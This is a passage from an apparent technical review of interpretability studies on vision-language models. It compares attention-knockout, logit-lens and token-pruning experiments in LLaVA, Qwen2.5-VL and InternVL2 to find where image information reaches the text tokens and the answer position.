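In the lower layers the correct answer has a probability near zero. Around the middle of the network it rises sharply, to between 20% and 70% depending on the question type. The rise comes just after the question tokens stop depending on the image, while the colon still depends on the question, as would be expected if the colon received a finished result from the question tokens. At first the more probable form of the answer is the lower-case "wood", but after about layer 20 its probability gradually falls to nearly zero and that of "Wood" rises, so the model seems to determine the answer's meaning in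 the middle layers and its capitalisation later.

The lens shows at which layers the answer appears, but not where it comes from. The curve would look similar if the colon attended directly to the object patches around the same layers. In Llama3-LLaVA-NeXT the lower-case phase is missing, perhaps because Llama 3 begins its answers with a line break, which may already call for a capital letter.

### Other models and other inputs

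Zhang and colleagues report the same overall pattern in all four models, but the size of the effects varies widely. In LLaVA-1.5 7B the early dip is much weaker. On ChooseAttr, blocking the question tokens from the image causes a drop of at most about 20%, compared with about 70% in the 13B model. On CompareAttr, the drop is about 16% in the 7B model and nearly complete in the 13B model.

LLaVA-v1.6-Vicuna-7B uses the same 7-billion-parameter version of Vicuna as LLaVA-1.5 7B, yet its drops reach about 40% on ChooseAttr and 90% on CompareAttr, so size alone cannot explain the difference. It also processes images differently and has more image tokens. If part of the early damage comes from removing tokens that heads normally attend to, having more of these tokens may increase the damage.

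The evidence for this view is weakest in Llama3-LLaVA-NeXT. Stopping the question tokens from attending to the image produces a single dip in the answer's probability, of about 7% on LogicalObj and up to about 30% on ChooseRel. Stopping the colon from attending to the question lowers the probability by no more than about 10% on any question type. Zhang and colleagues still see two stages in this model, because patches outside the object matter more in the lowest layers and the object's own patches matter more slightly higher up. But most of the answer's probability remains after each knockout, so much of the content may be reaching the colon by other means or in other layers.

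The pattern extends to harder questions. On OKVQA and A-OKVQA, whose questions require outside knowledge as well as the picture, LLaVA-1.5 13B again showed two dips between image and question, followed by a dependence of the colon on the question.

In another test, Zhang and colleagues replaced the image tokens with detailed captions and used plain Vicuna 13B, the language model from which LLaVA-1.5 13B starts. On the two question types they tried, the colon at the last position depended directly on the captions in the lower layers and, as before, on the question in the middle layers. Nine-layer knockouts can therefore detect when the last position depends directly on the context, so the lack of a drop for images is unlikely to be only a failure of the window to detect such dependence. However, the comparison changes the model as well as the input, since plain Vicuna has not been trained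 on images.

A last test removed the image tokens from the upper layers instead of blocking particular tokens from attending to them. In LLaVA-v1.6 13B, an average prompt has about 2,022 image tokens and 11 question tokens. Removing the image tokens from the final 20 layers left accuracy on the six question types intact and cut the running time by about 40%. By then, the image information needed for the answer has already moved into the text tokens. This limits every account that relies on image information moving in the upper layers, at least for short answers. But it doesn't favour the question tokens over the colon, since either could have received the information in the lower half of the network.

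The exact depth also depends on the model and the questions. *VisiPruner* (Fan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) studies how to discard image tokens without losing accuracy. In the 32-layer LLaVA-1.5 7B, removing the image tokens from layer 20 onward lowered the GQA score from 61.95 to 59.13, while removing them from layer 26 onward had almost no effect. The test covered all of GQA, including the question groups that Zhang and colleagues left out.

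### A second study with a different measure

Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *Lifting the Veil on Visual Information Flow in MLLMs*, also found that image content enters the text early. They began with a saliency score, which estimates how much each attention edge matters without blocking anything. For every layer $\ell$ they multiplied each attention weight by the gradient of the loss $\mathcal{L}$, the rate at which the model's error would change if that weight changed slightly, and summed over the heads:

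$$I_\ell = \left|\sum_h A_{h,\ell} \odot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A_{h,\ell}}\right|$$

Here $A_{h,\ell}$ is the matrix of attention weights in head $h$, and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. They then added up the entries for two kinds of edge, one where instruction tokens (the user's whole request, including any answer options) attend to image tokens, and one where image tokens attend to one another. In LLaVA-1.5 7B, the first kind scored far higher in layers 1–3, and the second kind scored higher in layers 8–16.

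Saliency and knockout can disagree because a gradient measures the effect of a tiny change, while a knockout removes the edge. The saliency scores also have an odd scale, with an average image token scoring 0.03% as important as an average instruction token even though the questions are about the image. The scores are better suited to comparing layers than to estimating how much content passes from image to text.

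Yin and colleagues therefore also intervened, setting the attention weights from instruction tokens to image tokens to zero in either the first five layers or the last five. They counted how often the model kept its original answer and compared the five most likely words before and after. Blocking attention in the first five layers changed the answers substantially, but blocking it in the last five did not. As a control, they blocked attention from randomly chosen tokens to the image tokens, which had only a minor effect. Losing image content thus matters more at the instruction tokens than at randomly chosen tokens.

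Yin and colleagues say they change the attention weights after the softmax, so the weights on the text do not grow as they do in an ordinary knockout. The damage therefore cannot come from extra attention to the text, but it can still come from the head's output lacking anything image-like.

The two studies agree about the lowest layers but not about the middle. Yin and colleagues hold that by layers 8–16 the image tokens mainly gather leftover information among themselves, while Zhang and colleagues find that the question tokens are reading the object patches around layer 10. Much of the difference lies in the measure. For the deeper layers, Yin and colleagues report a ratio:

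$$D_\ell = \log\frac{E_{vv,\ell}}{E_{vt,\ell}}$$

$E_{vv,\ell}$ is the damage from blocking attention among image tokens in layer $\ell$, and $E_{vt,\ell}$ is the damage from blocking attention from instruction tokens to image tokens. In LLaVA-1.5 13B, their ratio rises from about −0.5 in the shallow layers to about 1.2 in the deeper ones. But Yin and colleagues note that blocking attention among image tokens in the deeper layers has minimal impact on the answers, so a large ratio there can come from comparing two small numbers and does not rule out a second transfer into the text.

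Their method for discarding image tokens gives more practical evidence. After layer 2, it keeps the half of the image tokens that the instruction tokens attend to most, and after layer 8 it drops three quarters of those. With about 72 of 576 image tokens left, LLaVA-1.5 7B scored 77.2% on A-OKVQA, compared with 76.6% when it kept them all. On Flickr30k captioning, the same schedule lowered the model's score from 50.9 to 47.2, but making the second cut at layer 15 instead raised it to 51.3. Early transfer into the prompt may therefore be enough for a short answer but not for a description.

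### Does the early dip carry any content?

A head's attention weights must sum to 1, so many heads place a large share on tokens that contribute little to the output, called attention sinks. Fan and colleagues argue that image tokens in the lowest layers serve only as attention sinks. They attribute the early dip to disruption of the heads, not to image content being blocked from the question tokens.

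Their main test separates the two explanations. In chosen layers, they let every text position keep the total attention it gave to the image but moved all of it onto a single image token $k$:

$$A_{ik} \leftarrow \sum_{v \in V} A_{iv}, \qquad A_{iv} \leftarrow 0 \ \text{ for } v \neq k$$

$V$ is the set of image tokens. If 0.2 of the colon token's attention went to the image, that total stays the same, as does its attention to the text. But all of its image attention now goes to one patch out of 576, which might show a piece of ceiling.

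In LLaVA-1.5 7B, blocking all attention to the image in layers 1–2 lowered the GQA score from 61.95 to 57.41. Merging that attention onto one image token instead gave 61.98, with no loss. Tokens at four different positions in the image gave scores between 61.55 and 61.98, so the choice of token made little difference.

On four benchmarks, averaged over the 7B and 13B models, blocking all image tokens in layer 1 alone lowered the score from 72.6 to 65.2. Blocking them in layers 2–7, where the system prompt can take over as the sink, lowered it only to 72.1. These results leave little room for the objection that even a patch of ceiling holds a general impression of the scene, because the encoder lets patches exchange information, and that the first stage is supposed to deliver only such an impression. If a general impression does cross early, nearly all of what matters must cross in layer 1.

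This throws a different light on Zhang and colleagues' early dip. They count layers from 0, and every nine-layer window centred on layers 0 to 4 contains layer 0, while the window centred on layer 5 does not. A dip that ends around layer 4 is what one would see if the first layer were indispensable. Their tests of other window widths help to narrow this down. The approximate sizes of the largest drops on ChooseAttr, taken from Zhang and colleagues' plots, are:

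| Layers blocked together | Question tokens cannot read image | Last position cannot read question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 2% |
| 3 | 50% | 6% |
| 5 | 50% | 8% |
| 7 | 70% | 25% |
| 9 | 70% | 30% |
| 11 | 70% | 50% |
| 15 | 70% | 60% |

Three of the lowest layers are enough to account for most of the early damage. No single layer does, so the first layer alone does not explain the damage in the 13B model. The colon's dependence on the question grows much more steadily as the window widens, which suggests that the colon takes information from the question repeatedly over many layers. Blocking the colon from the image did not produce a clear drop at any window width.

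When Zhang and colleagues left the few image tokens with unusually large vectors unblocked, the order of the two stages stayed the same, but the drops became smaller. On QueryAttr, the largest drop shrank from about 70% to about 40%. Those few tokens may hold a summary of the picture, or they may simply absorb attention from the heads.

Unlike the early dip, the later one passes the test. In the middle layers of LLaVA-1.5 7B, blocking the image lowered the GQA score from 61.95 to 51.73, and merging the attention onto one token lowered it further, to 49.42. The model depends on particular patches in these layers. Blocking the 10% of image tokens that received the most attention in layers 9–15 lowered the score by almost eight points, while blocking the 10% that received the least did not lower it. These layers match those where Zhang and colleagues found that information moves from the object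 patches to the question tokens.

However, Fan and colleagues blocked or merged the attention of all text positions together, including the template tokens and the colon. Their results confirm that content crosses from image to text in the middle layers, but they don't show which text tokens receive it. The claim that the question tokens do depends on the drop of about 21% that Zhang and colleagues found near layer 10, together with the small effect of blocking attention from the colon to the image.

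## The view that the answer position reads the image tokens directly

On the direct route, "red" goes from the cup's image tokens to the last position without passing through the question. Zhang and colleagues found little sign of this when they blocked the last position from attending to the image. But when Neo and colleagues blocked a smaller set of these attention edges in LLaVA-1.5 7B, the model lost up to a third of its correct answers.

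### Naming the thing on the bench

Neo and colleagues used simple photographs from COCO, with fewer than four annotated objects, a small target object and no second object of the same kind. They also covered the target with noise and dropped every photograph in which the model still named it, because the model was probably relying on the surroundings.

The knockout experiment used handwritten questions about 100 images, such as "What is on the bench?" (answer "book") and "What is on the truck?" (answer "dog"). The questions avoided objects that their wording would suggest, such as a pillow on a bed. Each reply began with the supplied words "It is a", so that the next word had to be the object's name. This moves the last position from the colon to "a", and the preceding "It" and "is" can both take up image content and pass it on.

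Before blocking any attention, they checked which image tokens hold the object's identity. They replaced selected tokens with an average image token before the language model ran, and counted how many correct answers became wrong:

| Tokens replaced | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|
| The object's own (about 13) | 33% |
| The object's and one ring of neighbours (about 33) | 87% |
| 40 random tokens | 0% |
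| 250 random tokens | 17% |

So the object's identity is in and around its patches, and the surrounding ring matters a great deal. These percentages are all multiples of 1/90, which suggests that the model initially answered 90 of the 100 questions correctly.

### Blocking the last position from the object

Neo and colleagues then left the image tokens intact and blocked the last position from attending to some of them, in five overlapping ranges of layers and in all layers at once. The scores are relative accuracy, so 1.00 means no effect:

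| Image tokens hidden from the last position | Layers 1–10 | 5–14 | 11–20 | 15–24 | 21–31 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| Object and one ring | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Object and two rings | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.68 |
| Everything except the object and one ring | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.82 |

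Hiding the object and one ring reduces accuracy most in layers 15–24, to 0.82 of normal. If the model originally answered 90 questions correctly, it lost about 16 correct answers. With so few questions, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.73 to 0.89, which is still well below 1.00. The difference between one ring (0.82) and two rings (0.80) is about two questions, which is too small to be meaningful.

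The comparison with the last row of the table is the best evidence that the model is reading the object. Hiding all the other image tokens (about 540 of the 576) in layers 15–24 causes a drop of only 4%. If hiding tokens did damage merely by disturbing the heads, hiding more of them should normally do more damage.

The order reverses in the lowest layers, where hiding the rest of the image lowers accuracy to 0.88 and hiding the object has no effect. Neo and colleagues take this to mean that the model integrates the wider context first. However, blocking layers 5–14 does not lower accuracy, so the loss depends on layers 1–4. These are close to the layers where Fan and colleagues found that heads use image tokens only to absorb spare attention. Hiding the rest of the image removes 540 tokens, most of those available to absorb it, while hiding the object removes only 33. This would produce the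 same two results even if the model read no context. The result from the early layers is therefore much weaker evidence than the one from the later layers.

Neo and colleagues also applied the logit lens to the image tokens to see what they contain at these depths, using 170 photographs with larger objects. In the best layer for each photograph, an average of 23.7% of the object's tokens decoded to its name. The best layer was, on average, layer 25.7 of 33. Some tokens decoded to details more specific than the object's name. For example, tokens covering a patterned sweater decoded to fragments of "diamond" and to "cross".

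Some of an object's image tokens decode to its name under the logit lens, as expected if the last position reads the object there. But only a quarter of them do, even when the best layer is picked for each photograph, which inflates the figure. In Qwen2-VL-2B the share was 6.5%. The lens also cannot show that any other position reads this content.

Neo and colleagues repeated the knockout on LLaVA-Phi-3, which has the same general design but a different language model. Blocking attention from the last position to the object tokens again hurt performance most in the middle-to-late layers.

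Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *CircuitProbe*, extended the test to video. They used two versions of LLaVA-NeXT, a later model in the family, and started the reply with "The object is". Hiding the object and one ring around it in all layers lowered accuracy by 35% in the version trained on images and 38% in the version trained on video, close to the 33% that Neo and colleagues found. The effect was less confined to particular layers, though. Hiding the object in only the earliest range of layers lowered accuracy by 20–25%, whereas it had no effect in LLaVA-1.5. Hiding it in the middle-to-late range lowered accuracy by 28–33%.

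*CircuitProbe* also reports losses of up to 99% from hiding "all tokens except the object", and concludes that the model relies more on context than on the object when it forms its first word. As described, the hidden tokens may include the question. If they do, the last position could no longer attend to the question, and a large loss would be unsurprising.

### What the all-layer block leaves open

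When the last position cannot attend to the object's image tokens or the ring around them in any layer, LLaVA-1.5 still answers two thirds of the questions correctly. Leakage through neighbouring layers cannot explain this. An advocate of the text-mediated route can therefore argue that "bench", the question mark or some other position had already picked up information about the book, and that the direct read only adds to what the last position gets from there.

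The natural reply is that a third of the answers failed even though all those indirect routes were open. For these questions, at least, the indirect routes did not carry enough information.

This table can't show which side is right, because no row blocks all attention from the last position to the image. With the object and the ring around it blocked, "a" could still attend to about 540 other image tokens. Some of these may contain information about the book, added by the image encoder or within the language model.

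When Neo and colleagues replaced the object and its ring before the language model ran, only about 13% of the answers survived, so whatever the encoder had spread to the rest of the picture was rarely enough to produce the answer. About 60 of 90 answers survive the knockout, but only about 12 survive the replacement. So for at least 48 questions, a little over half, the content must have left the object's tokens inside the language model and, with the direct route closed, reached "a" through some position in between. These results don't establish whether that position belonged to the image, the question, the template or the words "It is".

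Later studies did hide the whole image from the last position in all layers, though with other models and mostly with other tasks. In *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost*, Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues (2026) asked three models whether a request was safe given a picture, for example whether to cross a road when the traffic light is red. With the image hidden from the last position, at least 92% of the gap between a model's verdicts on safe and unsafe versions of the same picture remained. They contrast this with Neo and colleagues' finding for object identity.

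Counting gives a similar result. Osaka and colleagues had Qwen2.5-VL-32B answer counting questions without reasoning first. Blocking the image from the template header that opens the reply, or from the answer itself, caused no observed loss, but blocking it from the question reduced performance.

These tasks differ from naming an object, so their results limit the direct view but don't refute it. Salazar and colleagues ran a closer test, repeating Neo and colleagues' object questions on Qwen3-VL-4B, also with "It is a". When they hid the whole image from the last position in every layer, accuracy rose by 1.4 percentage points. Yet their causal patching indicates that the model normally reads object identity directly, so preserved accuracy under knockout does not rule out the direct route.

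*Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) blocked attention to the object from every position after the image, including the question tokens and the last position. In the LLaVA models, this hurt performance when applied in the early to middle layers but made little difference in later layers. The blocked edges include those that Neo and colleagues blocked, so the models apparently did not need the last position to read the object directly in late layers to locate it. However, information about an object's position may take a different route from information about its name.

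### The claim that the last image tokens summarise the picture

Neo and colleagues also tested a rival account, in which the model first gathers the information needed to answer in a few image tokens. Basu, Grayson and colleagues proposed this account in *Understanding Information Storage and Transfer in Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2024). They studied questions that require factual knowledge as well as the image, such as "This building is located in which city?"

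In LLaVA 7B, Basu and colleagues found that the last token of the phrase "this building" drew most heavily on roughly the last 36 of the 576 image tokens, in the first attention layer. The last position in the prompt then drew on that phrase around layers 16 and 17. They hypothesise that the 36 tokens summarise the image information relevant to the question. Since image tokens cannot attend to the question, any such summary must be the same for every question.

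The evidence for these transfers is a quantity called the attention contribution. For a reading position $i$ and a source $j$ in layer $\ell$, it is

$$a_{ij}^{\ell} = \sum_{h} A_{ij}^{\ell,h}\, \left(x_j^{\ell-1} W_V^{\ell,h}\right) W_O^{\ell,h}$$

where $A_{ij}^{\ell,h}$ is the attention weight in head $h$, $x_j^{\ell-1}$ is the hidden state at $j$ from the layer below, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ are the matrices that turn this state into what the head adds at $i$. The result is a vector, the part of the attention output at $i$ that comes from $j$.

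This measurement comes from a run without any intervention, so the formula cannot detect whether later layers ignore or cancel some of a large contribution. Basu and colleagues found that contributions from the phrase to the last position in layers 16 and 17 were higher when the model answered correctly. These contributions scored 0.63 at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while the model's confidence scored 0.76.

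They also ran an intervention, but it did not test the 36 image tokens. They replaced "this building" with a name such as "Taj Mahal", so that the model no longer needed the picture, and then restored the original activations a few layers at a time. The results pointed to the feed-forward blocks of layers 1–4 as the place where the model retrieves the fact.

Neo and colleagues intervened on late image tokens by blocking the bottom row of the picture from reading all the other image tokens and, in a separate test, from reading the object and its ring. If the model collected the book's identity in that row before using it, accuracy should have dropped. Relative accuracy stayed at 1.00 when they applied the block in each range of layers and in all layers together. The test on LLaVA-Phi-3 also showed minimal effect.

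This rules out a summary that the language model assembles in the bottom row, at least for naming objects. It doesn't quite refute the claim that Basu and colleagues made. The bottom row has 24 tokens, so about a third of their 36 lie outside it. More importantly, they located the transfer in the first attention layer, which receives the image tokens as they come from the adapter, before the language model has passed any information between them. If the encoder had already put a summary in those tokens, the knockout would not remove it.

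The replacement experiment is a better test of that version. It left the late image tokens unchanged unless the object was at the bottom of the picture, yet 87% of the answers failed. A summary in the last 36 tokens was therefore not enough for the model to name a book on a bench. Fan and colleagues' test of merging image attention in the first two layers points to the same conclusion.

However, the tasks differ, as Neo and colleagues acknowledge. To answer a question about a building's city, the model has to recognise the building and then recall something about it, and it could plausibly do both at the words "this building". Answering "What is on the bench?" only requires naming an object in the image. Neither study hid the late image tokens from the text on factual questions, so the hypothesis remains untested for those questions.

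### Why two knockouts of the same edge disagree

The sharper conflict is with Zhang and colleagues, who tested the same model family.

| | Neo and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main model | LLaVA-1.5 7B | LLaVA-1.5 13B, with repeats on the 7B and two others |
| Image tokens hidden | The object's, with or without neighbours, or all the others | All |
| Questions | Name an object that the question does not mention | Six GQA types, three of which offer two options |
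| Last position | "a" in "It is a" | The colon after "Assistant" |
| Layers blocked together | Ten or eleven, or all | Nine, with widths from 1 to 15 as a check |
| Score | Share of correct answers that stay correct | Change in the answer's probability |
| Number of questions | 100 | 5,525 |

Several of these differences cannot explain the conflict. Model size cannot, because Zhang and colleagues report the same pattern in LLaVA-1.5 7B. The choice of image tokens makes the conflict harder to explain. Zhang and colleagues blocked the whole image, so if the damage comes from lost content, they should have seen at least as much damage as from blocking only the object and its neighbours.

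The number of blocked layers doesn't explain the disagreement either. Neo and colleagues saw an 18% loss with ten layers blocked, and Zhang and colleagues' nine-layer window is nearly as wide. Zhang and colleagues also blocked up to 15 layers on one question type and still saw no clear drop. They never blocked all layers, so they have no result to compare with the 0.67, but the results conflict even without that comparison.

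The smaller study's sample size can explain some noise, but it can hardly explain 16 lost answers out of 90 in the middle-to-late layers, especially when hiding the much larger remainder of the image in the same layers led to about four lost answers.

The difference in scores may explain part of the conflict, but only in combination with the difference in questions. Probability is usually more sensitive than accuracy, so Zhang and colleagues, who measure probability, would be expected to find larger effects. Near a tie, however, accuracy is more sensitive. If "book" has a probability of 0.35 and "magazine" 0.33, a knockout that swaps the two values makes the answer wrong, but the probability of "book" falls by only 6%. Near ties are more likely when any noun could follow "It is a" than when the question offers wood or metal.

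That leaves the questions and the start of the reply. When a question offers options, such as wood or metal, image content can mark the right word in the prompt. The question "What is on the bench?" doesn't contain the answer, "book", so the model could plausibly read it from the image tokens at the last position instead. The slight drop that Zhang and colleagues saw on QueryAttr, whose questions don't list their answers, fits this explanation.

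The words "It is a" add positions that can relay image content, which should make a knockout at "a" less harmful. But they also put the last position inside the answer, where the model must produce a noun and may need to attend to the object's image tokens again, which would make the knockout more harmful. Neither study varied the start of the reply while keeping the questions fixed.

Salazar and colleagues come closest to separating the two factors, though they used causal patching on Qwen3-VL-4B. The model read the identity of simple coloured shapes directly from the image tokens, even without "It is a" before the answer. When the prompt listed the possible answers, more of the content went through the text. Of the differences between the two studies, the type of question is therefore the most likely main cause of their different results.

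## The view that the prompt holds a summary and details are read while the answer is written

Zhang et al. and Neo et al. scored a single word of each answer. In a longer answer, the model can also read the image tokens as it writes each new word, so the prompt does not need to hold everything the answer mentions. Kaduri et al. argue that when a model describes a picture, the text of the prompt holds a rough summary, perhaps "a kitchen with a table", and the model gets details such as the red cup from the image tokens when it writes about them.

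### Three blocks on a description

Kaduri and colleagues asked InternVL2-76B to "describe the image" for about 80 COCO photographs, and repeated the tests on LLaVA-1.5 7B. They divided all positions into image tokens, prompt text, and generated words. They blocked attention to the image from the prompt text, from the generated words, or from both. They scored the results with the F1 measure described earlier, which has a practical ceiling of about 0.8.

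| Positions that could not read the image | Layers blocked | F1 for InternVL2-76B |
|---|---|---|
| Generated words | All | 0.4 |
| Prompt text | All | 0 |
| Generated words, prompt text, or both | All except 20–40 | 0.75–0.81 |

When the generated words could not read the image, the model could get information about it only from the prompt. It still described a photograph of a black cat in a bathroom sink as a black cat in a sink, but left out the tap, the mouthwash and the toothpaste. It described a Marine in a white cap holding a smartphone as a person in a dark outfit and a black cap. Letting the generated words read the image in layers 20–40 brought the score back almost to its ceiling, so those layers are enough to supply the missing detail. In LLaVA-1.5 the important layers are 4–20, which make up about half of the network, compared with a quarter in the first model.

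Kaduri and colleagues also tested what the prompt text holds. They kept its states from the description run, discarded the image tokens, and asked InternVL2 new yes-or-no questions from the MME benchmark, on which guessing scores 50%. They also tried keeping the 5% of image tokens that had received the most attention. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Question about | Whole image | Prompt text only | Prompt text and 5% of image tokens |
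|---|---|---|---|
| Presence of an object | 98.3 | 56.7 | 91.7 |
| Number of objects | 81.7 | 46.7 | 85.0 |
| Colour | 86.7 | 46.7 | 80.0 |
| Type of scene | 83.5 | 73.5 | 83.0 |
| Identity of a celebrity | 83.2 | 70.0 | 79.4 |
| Average of ten types | 84.8 | 61.0 | 81.5 |

"Summary" is a fair word because the prompt text kept the type of scene and often the identity of the person in it, but the model did no better than guessing on counts and colours. The prompt text would probably not hold the redness of the cup either, at least after a request that does not mention the cup. Zhang and colleagues' questions did name the relevant objects, so their question tokens would be expected to take in more specific content.

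Kaduri and colleagues also report that the prompt text receives over 60% of the attention from generated words, although it makes up less than 5% of the sequence. This is weak evidence that the prompt holds a summary of the image, because a token can receive a lot of attention without contributing to accuracy. Gupta, Gandhi and Tapaswi (2026), in *Attending to Multimodal Generation One Token at a Time*, describe a reply from LLaVA-OneVision 7B in which the first token of the input drew about 30% of the attention. Across their test set, blocking that token did not lower the model's accuracy.

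### What a refusal measures

Kaduri and colleagues conclude that the summary in the prompt is essential, but the score of 0 may only reflect replies that contained no description. That score looks like the strongest result because the generated words could attend to every image token in every layer. In the published examples, however, InternVL2 produced replies such as "I'm sorry, I can't provide a description of an image", which score 0 whatever the model's hidden states contain.

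The design of the test makes refusals likely. It treats the last position as prompt text, so the image cannot affect the first word of the reply, and the model produces the same word it would without a picture. If that word is "I'm", then "sorry" is likely to follow, and each further word of the refusal makes the next one more likely. The model may have refused only because it had no information from the image when it produced the first word.

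Gupta and colleagues hid the image from Qwen2.5-VL-7B only at the step where it had to name a fruit. In about 44% of cases, the model responded that the question did not apply or that there was no image. In one example, it went on to say that no image had been provided, although it could access the image again by then. The LLaVA-OneVision models they tested rarely did this, so the behavior probably depends on how a model was trained.

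LLaVA-1.5 gives a better test of whether the prompt holds a summary, because under the same block it still wrote descriptions, but of the wrong picture. It described pigeons gathered around a piece of bread as a person in a tie outside a shop, and a Marine looking at his phone as a person at a computer screen. The cat in the sink was still a cat, but on a table. LLaVA-1.5 normally opens with "The image features", which requires no knowledge of the picture, and every position after the prompt could read the image tokens. Access to the image during the answer was therefore not enough to describe these pictures correctly, and because the model did not refuse, a refusal cannot explain the errors.

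These are only three published examples, and they leave two explanations open. The model may need the summary to find the relevant image details as it generates each word, or prompt states with no image content may disrupt all later processing. For InternVL2, at least, the lost access in the lowest layers cannot be the cause, because the descriptions stayed nearly intact when all text tokens could attend to the image only in layers 20–40.

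It is also uncertain whether the question tokens hold the summary. "Describe the image" is only a few tokens long, but Kaduri and colleagues count 60 tokens in what they call the query. Most of the others probably belong to the chat template and the system prompt, and only tokens after the image can hold any of its content. Kim and colleagues found that the template's role words and the last position receive image information, so these positions may hold part of the summary. The experiments do show that some text between the image and the answer holds a rough description of the picture.

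### Where the details come from

To find out where the details come from, Kaduri and colleagues studied objects that InternVL2 normally mentioned but left out when they blocked attention from the generated words to the image. They outlined each object with a segmentation model and checked where in the image attention from the words naming it peaked. In the middle layers, the peak was on the object or within one token of it for almost 73% of 231 objects.

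Attention peaks can easily land on large objects by chance, so the rise in the middle layers relative to other layers is more informative than the 73%. These objects are also the ones that disappear when the generated words lose access to the image, so the attention weights and the knockout results support each other. LLaVA-1.5 shows the same rise in its middle layers, but its peaks are less accurate.

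The model needs few image tokens for this. When the generated words could attend to only the 5% of image tokens that received the most attention, about 80 of InternVL2's 1,600, the F1 score was already near its plateau.

### Reading the image at the word that needs it

Gupta and colleagues prescribed the form of the reply so that the model had to look up a particular fact at a fixed point, which a free description does not require. Their models had to start with "The fruit in the image is", name the fruit in a photograph, and then solve an unrelated arithmetic puzzle. Attention to the image peaked at the fruit's name and fell when the models wrote the number. When the instructions put the puzzle first, the peak came later in the reply, again at the fruit's name.

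They then hid the image at chosen steps in two ways. "Lazy" blocking stops only the position producing the next word from reading the image. "Total" blocking also stops every other position after the image from reading it, so no copy of the content can reach that word. The table gives the percentage of correct fruit names.

| Block | LLaVA-OneVision 0.5B | LLaVA-OneVision 7B | Qwen2.5-VL 3B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B |
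|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.1 | 64.9 | 64.8 | 65.3 |
| Lazy, at the fruit's name | 6.4 | 33.4 | 36.1 | 46.7 |
| Total, at the fruit's name | 31.1 | 15.0 | 37.3 | 28.5 |
| Total, during the words before it | 69.1 | 70.9 | 65.5 | 69.5 |

Hiding the image during the introductory words did not reduce performance. Hiding it only from the position that generates the fruit's name reduced performance by 19 to 59 percentage points, even though the prompt and earlier words had attended to the image as usual. This agrees with Neo and colleagues' result for the object after "It is a" and extends the finding of a direct route to four more models.

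Other positions still contributed. In LLaVA-OneVision 7B, total blocking removed another 18 points and left accuracy at about the level of guessing, since a model that always answered "strawberry" would score 19%. In Qwen2.5-VL 3B, total blocking did no more damage than lazy blocking. This may be because these Qwen prompts put the instructions before the image, so the question tokens could not hold any of its content. However, Qwen2.5-VL 7B used the same order and still lost another 18 points, so some image information must have reached the answer through template tokens or the earlier words of the reply.

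The intervention also adds some noise to the scores. The smallest model did worse under lazy blocking than under total blocking, mainly because it more often denied the fruit or answered with a noun from the puzzle, as in "the fruit in the image is money". Some Qwen replies recovered after the block with phrases like "not oranges; it is a close-up of oranges", which counted as correct. Models of very different sizes all start at about 65%, so the labels or the scoring may be limiting the baseline.

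Raising attention at the right moment improved performance. In another task, a caption contradicted the picture about where two objects were, and the model had to report both versions. LLaVA-OneVision 7B got both right in 21.3% of cases. Gupta and colleagues raised the score to 49.8% by increasing the model's attention to the image at the first word of the picture's version, and to the caption at the first word of the caption's version. Increasing attention to the image throughout the reply instead lowered the score to 8.6%.

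### Scoring whole captions and chains of reasoning

Longer answers need a different score, because small changes in every word multiply. Saporita, Pipoli and colleagues (2026), in *FG-TRACER*, measured the change in the average probability per token. For an answer of $L$ tokens with probabilities $p_i$ in the normal run and $\hat{p}_i$ under knockout, the score is

$$\Delta = \left[\left(\prod_{i=1}^{L} \frac{\hat{p}_i}{p_i}\right)^{1/L} - 1\right] \times 100\%$$

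If every token in a 125-token answer becomes 5% less likely, the score is −5%, but the probability of the whole answer falls by 99.84%. The average can also hide a serious failure on a single token. If "red" becomes a hundred times less likely and the other 124 tokens keep their probabilities, the score is only −3.6%.

Saporita and colleagues applied attention knockout to captioning in LLaVA-1.5 13B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Llama 3.2-Vision 11B, which reads the image through separate cross-attention layers. In all three models, stopping the last position from attending to the image substantially damaged captions, in layers after those where the other text positions take in image information. Zhang and colleagues saw almost no such effect for most short answers in LLaVA-1.5 13B. Both studies blocked nine layers at a time, so their results on this shared model are the clearest sign that captions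 depend more on direct reading of the image than short answers do.

Experiments that remove image tokens altogether also support this view. *Do Vision Language Models Need to Process Image Tokens?* (2026) found that dropping the tokens after the shallow layers hurt captions much more than one-token answers in every model tested.

The results are weaker evidence about the prompt, because Saporita and colleagues treat all text except the last position as one group. During a long answer, that group appears to include the words already written. If blocking the group from attending to the image makes a caption worse, the cause may be the block on the prompt or the block on earlier parts of the caption.

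Saporita and colleagues also scored individual words. In LLaVA-1.5's captions, blocking the text group from the image made "another" 70% less likely and "near" 55% less likely, but "food" only 1% less likely. They explain that "food" usually follows "a plate of" or "a bowl of", so the model can predict it from the caption so far, which already contains the relevant visual content.

In reasoning about charts, the words that depended most on the image included "examine" and "first", which describe nothing in the picture. Such words may occur where the text could continue in several ways and the image influences which one the model produces. The comparison also covers only the most frequent words, so it gives little evidence about rarer words that name a particular object, for which Kaduri and colleagues saw the model read directly from the image.

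For the charts, Saporita and colleagues compared generating a full chain of reasoning with generating only the final answer when the finished chain was given as input. In the second case, blocking attention from the text to the image made almost no difference in Llama 3.2-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL, and less difference in LLaVA-1.5 than it had in the first case. Once the reasoning is written out, the models draw the final answer mostly from that text.

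### When the model reasons before it answers

Osaka and colleagues tested this dependence on the model's own writing more closely, mainly in the 64-layer Qwen2.5-VL-32B and partly in InternVL3-14B. Most of their questions required a count, such as the number of blue objects among six or seven coloured shapes. They measured knockout loss, as defined earlier.

When the model answered directly, it needed access to the image only while processing the question. The question tokens needed this access in layers up to about 44 for the coloured shapes and up to about 24 for photographs from TallyQA, a counting benchmark.

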